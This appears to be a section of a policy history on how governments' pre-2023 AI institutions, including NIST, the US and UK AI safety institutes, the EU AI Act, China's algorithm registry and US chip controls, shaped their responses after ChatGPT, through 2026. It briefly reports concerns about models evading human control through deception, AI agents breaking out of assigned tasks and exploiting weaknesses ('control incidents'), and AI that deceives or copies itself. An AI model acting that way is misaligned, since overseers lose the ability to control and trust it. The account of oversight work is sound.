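I. J. Good's intelligence explosion was therefore a poor basis for a statute in 2016 or 2019. Nobody could have said which systems such a law should cover, and a bad definition might have lasted for decades. But governments did not need a consensus on AGI to measure progress, hire people who understood the technology or decide in advance what would change their minds. In 2016 the White House committee had already recommended watching for milestones, so the case for preparing does not rest only on hindsight. Governments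 can fairly be criticized for losing years of preparation, but much less so for not regulating.

Some of that preparation would have satisfied the critics on the other side too. Inspectors who can test whether a model hides dangerous behaviour could also test whether it rejects women's job applications, and in 2022 most governments had few people who could do either.

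## What the pre-2023 institutions contributed after ChatGPT

Some pre-2023 institutions contributed useful texts and legal powers to the response to ChatGPT, while others contributed very little. China had rules for chatbots in force within nine months of ChatGPT's release, partly because it could send companies to a registry it had opened in 2022. The British government had promised in September 2021 to assess the long-term risks of AI. But when the investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to lead a taskforce on AI, the department in charge of AI policy had one AI researcher, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*. This suggests that Britain built its response mostly from scratch and bypassed the bodies it already had.

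### From NIST's framework to a center for "Super Intelligence"

NIST, the US standards agency, finished its voluntary AI risk framework in January 2023. That October, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave NIST 270 days to write a companion to the framework for generative AI. NIST's *Executive Order Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* records that a draft came out in April 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* describes the order as building on the framework and on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

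The order's reporting duties were new, but Biden imposed them under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Developers of the largest models had to tell the government what they were training, how they protected it and how it performed in red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. The models of concern included any that might evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Until officials set other limits, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. Such a cluster would need about 320,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips and, at full speed, could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days.

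President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. NIST's framework remained in place, but that July the administration told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up inside NIST, also had a mixed inheritance. Senators who wanted $10 million for it argued that it would use work "already underway within NIST", in a letter published by the Office of Senator Young. The money came out of NIST's own research budget, which Congress had just cut from $890 million to $857 million, as Szakal (2024), in *NIST Budget Update*, told the agency's advisers. Its leaders came from several places, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S.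 AI Safety Institute*:

| Leader in April 2024 | Post | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | White House economic policy staff |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | NIST's chief AI adviser |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Alignment Research Center, a non-profit; earlier OpenAI |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | University of Southern California; earlier two federal research agencies |
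| Mara Campbell | Acting chief operating officer | Another Commerce Department agency |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Stanford University |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | National AI Initiative Office; earlier NIST, on the risk framework |

Latonero's last job had been in the White House office that the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 created. But Christiano, who was to design and run the tests of new models, came from outside government.

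In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as the Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order kept the definition from the 2020 act, which Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes, so for now the new term officially covers ordinary software such as spam filters.

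By then the administration had partly bypassed the center. On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before developers released them to other trusted partners. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA were to design it and had only to consult NIST, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Officials also told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out the order, according to unnamed sources in the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In a letter included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let the center resume publishing.

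In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the center had $10 million a year, no permanent director and a new, informal duty to report to a White House office. It also said the center had stopped publishing its research, which overstates the case. In July, the center and its British counterpart published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. The center also asked for comments on draft testing guidance in late November, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

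NIST's older work on cybersecurity proved as useful as its AI framework. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for laboratories whose AI agents break out of their assigned tasks. The agencies used NIST's existing guidance on cyber incidents, in which somebody attacks a computer system, but had to define a "control incident", in which the AI system itself causes the trouble by taking significant actions that nobody told it to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that laboratories should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, and should start or resume a training run only when their leaders are satisfied. This leaves the decision to the company, as the 2023 framework does.

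### Britain's taskforce and the Office for AI

The British government committed an initial £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The government modelled it on a taskforce that had bought vaccines quickly during the pandemic.

Ministers first described the taskforce as a way to help Britain adopt safe AI, which was close to the older emphasis on growth. On 7 September they renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, telling the UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk. In its first report, the taskforce called itself "a start-up inside government" and argued that without neutral testers, companies would be "marking their own homework" (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). One existing team, the data scientists at 10 Downing Street, supplied it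 with computing infrastructure. Hogarth (2023) reported at the end of October that the research team had tripled and had 11 partner organisations. By the following May, the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute and had more than 30 technical researchers. Its chief technology officer was Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, who had attended the OECD's closed workshop in 2022.

The older bodies became less prominent at the same time. The advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation officially closed on 9 September 2023, according to Computer Weekly. In February 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology renamed the center the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The government also dropped the Office for Artificial Intelligence's separate name and moved its work into the department's policy directorate. The office's policy work continued there, but the government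 gave the technical assessment of advanced AI to new people.

The institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and still has no legal power to inspect a company's models. In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished its parent department, and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the Institute of Directors' *After DSIT where does UK tech policy go from here*. This put the testers in the same department as Britain's emergency planners. According to Associated Press figures, the institute's budget is about eight times that of the American center.

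### What survived of the Council's clauses

The final AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter. Several ideas from the Council's draft of December 2022 are still recognisable in it:

| Issue | Council, December 2022 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Information for companies building on a model | Developers share what those companies need, but may protect trade secrets | Much the same |
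| Opt-out | Exclude all high-risk uses in the instructions | None of this kind |
| When the duties start | After the Commission adopts detailed rules | August 2025, a date set in the law |
| Reporting of serious incidents by developers | Not included for general-purpose systems | Required for models with systemic risk |
| Research and development before release | Exempt | Generally exempt |

The largest addition was a tier for models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must test such a model, reduce its systemic risks and protect it from theft. The Act's recitals mention problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", a concern that the EU's expert group had cut from its ethics guidelines in 2019. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice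 from July 2025 to show that they comply, and it includes loss of control among the risks they should assess.

The exemption for work before release is only partial. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, and it can learn this before training ends.

The Commission built its AI Office around the directorate that had prepared the 2021 proposal, and the directorate's head, Lucilla Sioli, became head of the office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

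### China's registry and the chatbot rules

China reused its earlier rules most directly. The Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require providers to label images and videos under the deep-synthesis provisions. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. The internet regulator, the CAC, therefore did not need to create a new filing duty in the measures.

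Six other agencies signed the final measures, including the science ministry, which had not signed either of the earlier sets of rules. The measures were milder than the CAC's April draft. They exempted systems that companies do not offer to the public in China, and they required providers only to improve the accuracy of training data, whereas the draft would have required them to guarantee it.

In practice, the larger change was that officials now expected to approve a public chatbot before its launch, not just to receive a filing afterwards. By the end of 2024 they had registered 302 generative AI services. A technical standard from February 2024 set out how companies should test their systems, largely for banned political content and other unlawful answers. It also called for attention to long-term risks such as AI that deceives people or copies itself, but included no test for these.

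The registry therefore became more like a licensing system, but it still does not cover powerful systems that a laboratory uses only internally. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added a general article on AI that calls for ethical norms and risk monitoring.

### The chip formula and its changing purpose

The US Commerce Department still scores chips with its formula from October 2022, but what it does with the score has changed several times.

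In October 2023 the department replaced its threshold for communication speed with one for "performance density", a chip's score divided by its area. This stopped sales of the A800, Nvidia's earlier workaround. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368 (148 trillion operations a second × 16 bits), just below a new limit of 2,400. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to extend licensing to most of the world and to the weights of the most advanced models, the numbers that training produces. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May, before companies had to comply.

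The US then loosened its policy towards China. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The next month the department began considering licences case by case for chips scoring below 21,000, provided their memory was not too fast. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the original threshold of 4,800. The inherited law let officials restrict chips but did not commit them to keeping a large lead over China.

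### Did the earlier work make governments faster?

If preparation determined speed, the best-prepared governments should have responded first. The dates only partly fit:

| Response | Months after ChatGPT | What officials already had |
|---|---|---|
| UK promises £100 million for a taskforce | 5 | Promises without a budget, and hardly any specialists |
| China's generative AI measures take effect | 8½ | A registry and rules on synthetic content |
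| US tightens its chip controls | 10½ | A formula, thresholds and a licensing system |
| US announces its AI Safety Institute | 11 | A framework and the staff who wrote it |
| EU duties on general-purpose models begin | 32 | A draft law with clauses on such systems |

Britain moved first despite having the least to build on, but it did so by promising money, which is much quicker than passing a law. The binding measures all relied on texts or powers that existed before ChatGPT. The American reporting duties, for example, relied on the Defense Production Act.

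The EU probably saved the most time. The AI Act took a little over 39 months from proposal to entry into force. If the Commission had started with a new proposal in March 2023 and moved at the same pace, the law would have entered into force in the summer of 2026, almost two years later than it did. The drawback of using the old draft was that negotiators had to fit rules for general-purpose models into a law designed around products with a stated purpose.

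The argument that governments started afresh is strongest for technical staff. Britain hired nearly all its researchers after ChatGPT, and the American institute recruited its head of AI safety from a non-profit. Hogarth had an interest in stressing how little he had inherited, just as the senators had an interest in telling Congress that $10 million would extend existing work. His count also left out experts outside a single department. Still, the difference between one researcher and thirty is too large to be explained by how he presented it.

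Government testing of unreleased frontier models had little precedent before 2023. The Pentagon had tested systems it meant to buy, and Brockman had suggested in 2016 that laboratories meet officials regularly, but no civilian office routinely examined a company's most capable model before its release. EIN Presswire's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the American center had completed more than 40 evaluations by spring 2026, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers could see what the model could do as well as what it would refuse. The British institute does similar work. Companies in both countries take part voluntarily and can withdraw.
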